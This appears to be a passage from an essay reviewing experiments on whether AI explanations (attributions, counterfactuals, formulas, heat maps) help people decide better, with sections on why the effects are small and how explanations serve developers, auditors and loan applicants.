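These experiments used linear models and networks that classified images or short texts, and most of the explanations were formulas, highlighted words or heat maps. The papers in *AutoAnalysis* concern generative AI, and some of the tasks involve creating something rather than choosing an answer. The explanation can be a fluent paragraph that the system writes itself, and it may not describe how the system produced its output. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article, reports researchers' concern that such text can increase trust without increasing accuracy.

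The results of people working with AI have changed less than the technology. In a 2024 meta-analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The new analysis found differences of 0.53 and 0.35. The two analyses share almost no studies.

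### Which kind of explanation works best

Haag compared three kinds of explanation with predictions alone.

| Kind of explanation | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals, including anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only attributions had a statistically significant effect, but this doesn't show that they are better than the other two, because the intervals overlap heavily and a test found no differences among the three. The studies mostly used post-hoc methods, so they can't show whether simple models would do better.

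Experiments that directly compare several kinds of explanation tend to measure other outcomes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 118 people received counterfactual images, LIME explanations or heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. Greater trust is also an advantage only if the model is reliable.

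Offering every kind of explanation at once may not help. The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment rated the combined explanations highly but didn't clearly predict the network better with them. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explanations, found that showing several types together could increase mental effort.

### Why the effects are small

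One possible reason is that explanations give people too much to take in. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment by telling some of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, but this difference essentially disappeared among those who got the message. In the first two experiments, the eight-feature formula, which gave people the most to read, also led to the worst estimates of ordinary prices. Both results fit information overload, but the message told people exactly where to look, so it may have worked by giving them a hint rather than by overcoming overload.

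Another account is that explanations make people trust a model more than they should. Testing this requires separate results for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, as in the experiments of Bansal and Jabbour. Bansal's results support the account on two of the three tasks, but Jabbour's don't, since the heat maps didn't worsen the effect of the biased model. The apartment experiments don't fit the account well either. In the third one, people gave an estimate, saw the model's prediction and then revised their estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula moved no further towards the prediction than those who saw the eight-feature black box.

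A more direct test is to give people false explanations. For ten cases in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the features and their contributions without telling the doctors. If shuffled explanations changed the doctors' decisions as much as real ones, the explanations' content couldn't be the cause.

Unfaithful explanations could also be to blame, but not for the apartment results, because the formula people saw was the model itself. They also don't easily account for Jabbour's results, since the heat maps pointed to the biased model's actual fault. Bansal and colleagues replaced LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher and found no significant improvement. The researcher chose phrases that supported an answer without knowing how the AI had reached it, so the study tested whether more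 convincing explanations help, rather than more faithful ones. Testing whether faithfulness helps would require keeping the predictions the same and varying only how faithful the explanations are.

Sometimes the user or the explanation has little to add. If an AI is right whenever its user is, the user can only make the result worse. Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the AI's accuracy to people's, but explanations still didn't help. An explanation can also be useless because it contains only what the user already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments with this in mind. In one, all three kinds of explanation improved people's ability to detect deceptive texts. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations gave them little new information, since readers can already see that a word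 like "disappointed" is negative.

Finally, the interface may not prompt people to use their own judgement. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. But this comparison is between separate experiments. Participants also saw their earlier estimates when they gave their final ones, so either the early judgement or the reminder could have made the difference.

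To benefit from explanations, people may also need to find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. Among those with explanations, feedback on outcomes was associated with an improvement of 0.60 standard deviations in the team's performance relative to its better member (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Only 6 of the 124 studies in an earlier survey had given such feedback. Feedback doesn't always make explanations useful, though. Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still helped no more than confidence scores alone.

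In two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively. This benefit would not have shown up in an experiment that measured only how well people corrected the AI's answers.

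### Developers, auditors and applicants

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the apartment formula to find the model's mistake. The formula added a large amount for each bathroom, so they could see that the model would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, and they designed the test cases accordingly. They understood linear models and were looking for a fault, while their participants were trying to price an apartment. The same explanation can therefore help a developer find a fault and distract a user from it.

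This is one example rather than a controlled comparison. Developers can also be misled, and Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to overtrust models they were considering using. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested a task closer to a developer's, in which people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. The simplest explanation method, a form of linear regression, worked best. The number of features shown had no detectable effect, although the apartment experiments had found that people predict a model's output better when the model has fewer features.

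Afroogh and colleagues strongly criticize post-hoc explanations for users but accept that the same tools can be useful for debugging. They also describe Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems. Systems that let users interact with them and adapted in response contributed the most to understanding, but they were the least common.

Auditors also have a different task from clinicians. Jabbour's participants saw the biased model's output for three patients and had to diagnose each one. An auditor could compare heat maps for hundreds of patients without diagnosing any of them, and might notice that the model kept highlighting bones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* treats audits as a separate use for this reason, and assesses explanations by how much they help to identify threats in a model's behaviour. That benefit depends on who chooses the explanations. The law students, for example,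 trusted a biased bail model after seeing a surrogate that left out race and gender.

Most of these experiments put people in the loan officer's position rather than Ana's. She doesn't need to predict the model's other scores or decide when to overrule it. An experiment for people like her would give refused applicants different explanations, then measure how many found errors in their records, how many changed something that mattered to the decision, and how many got the loan when they reapplied.
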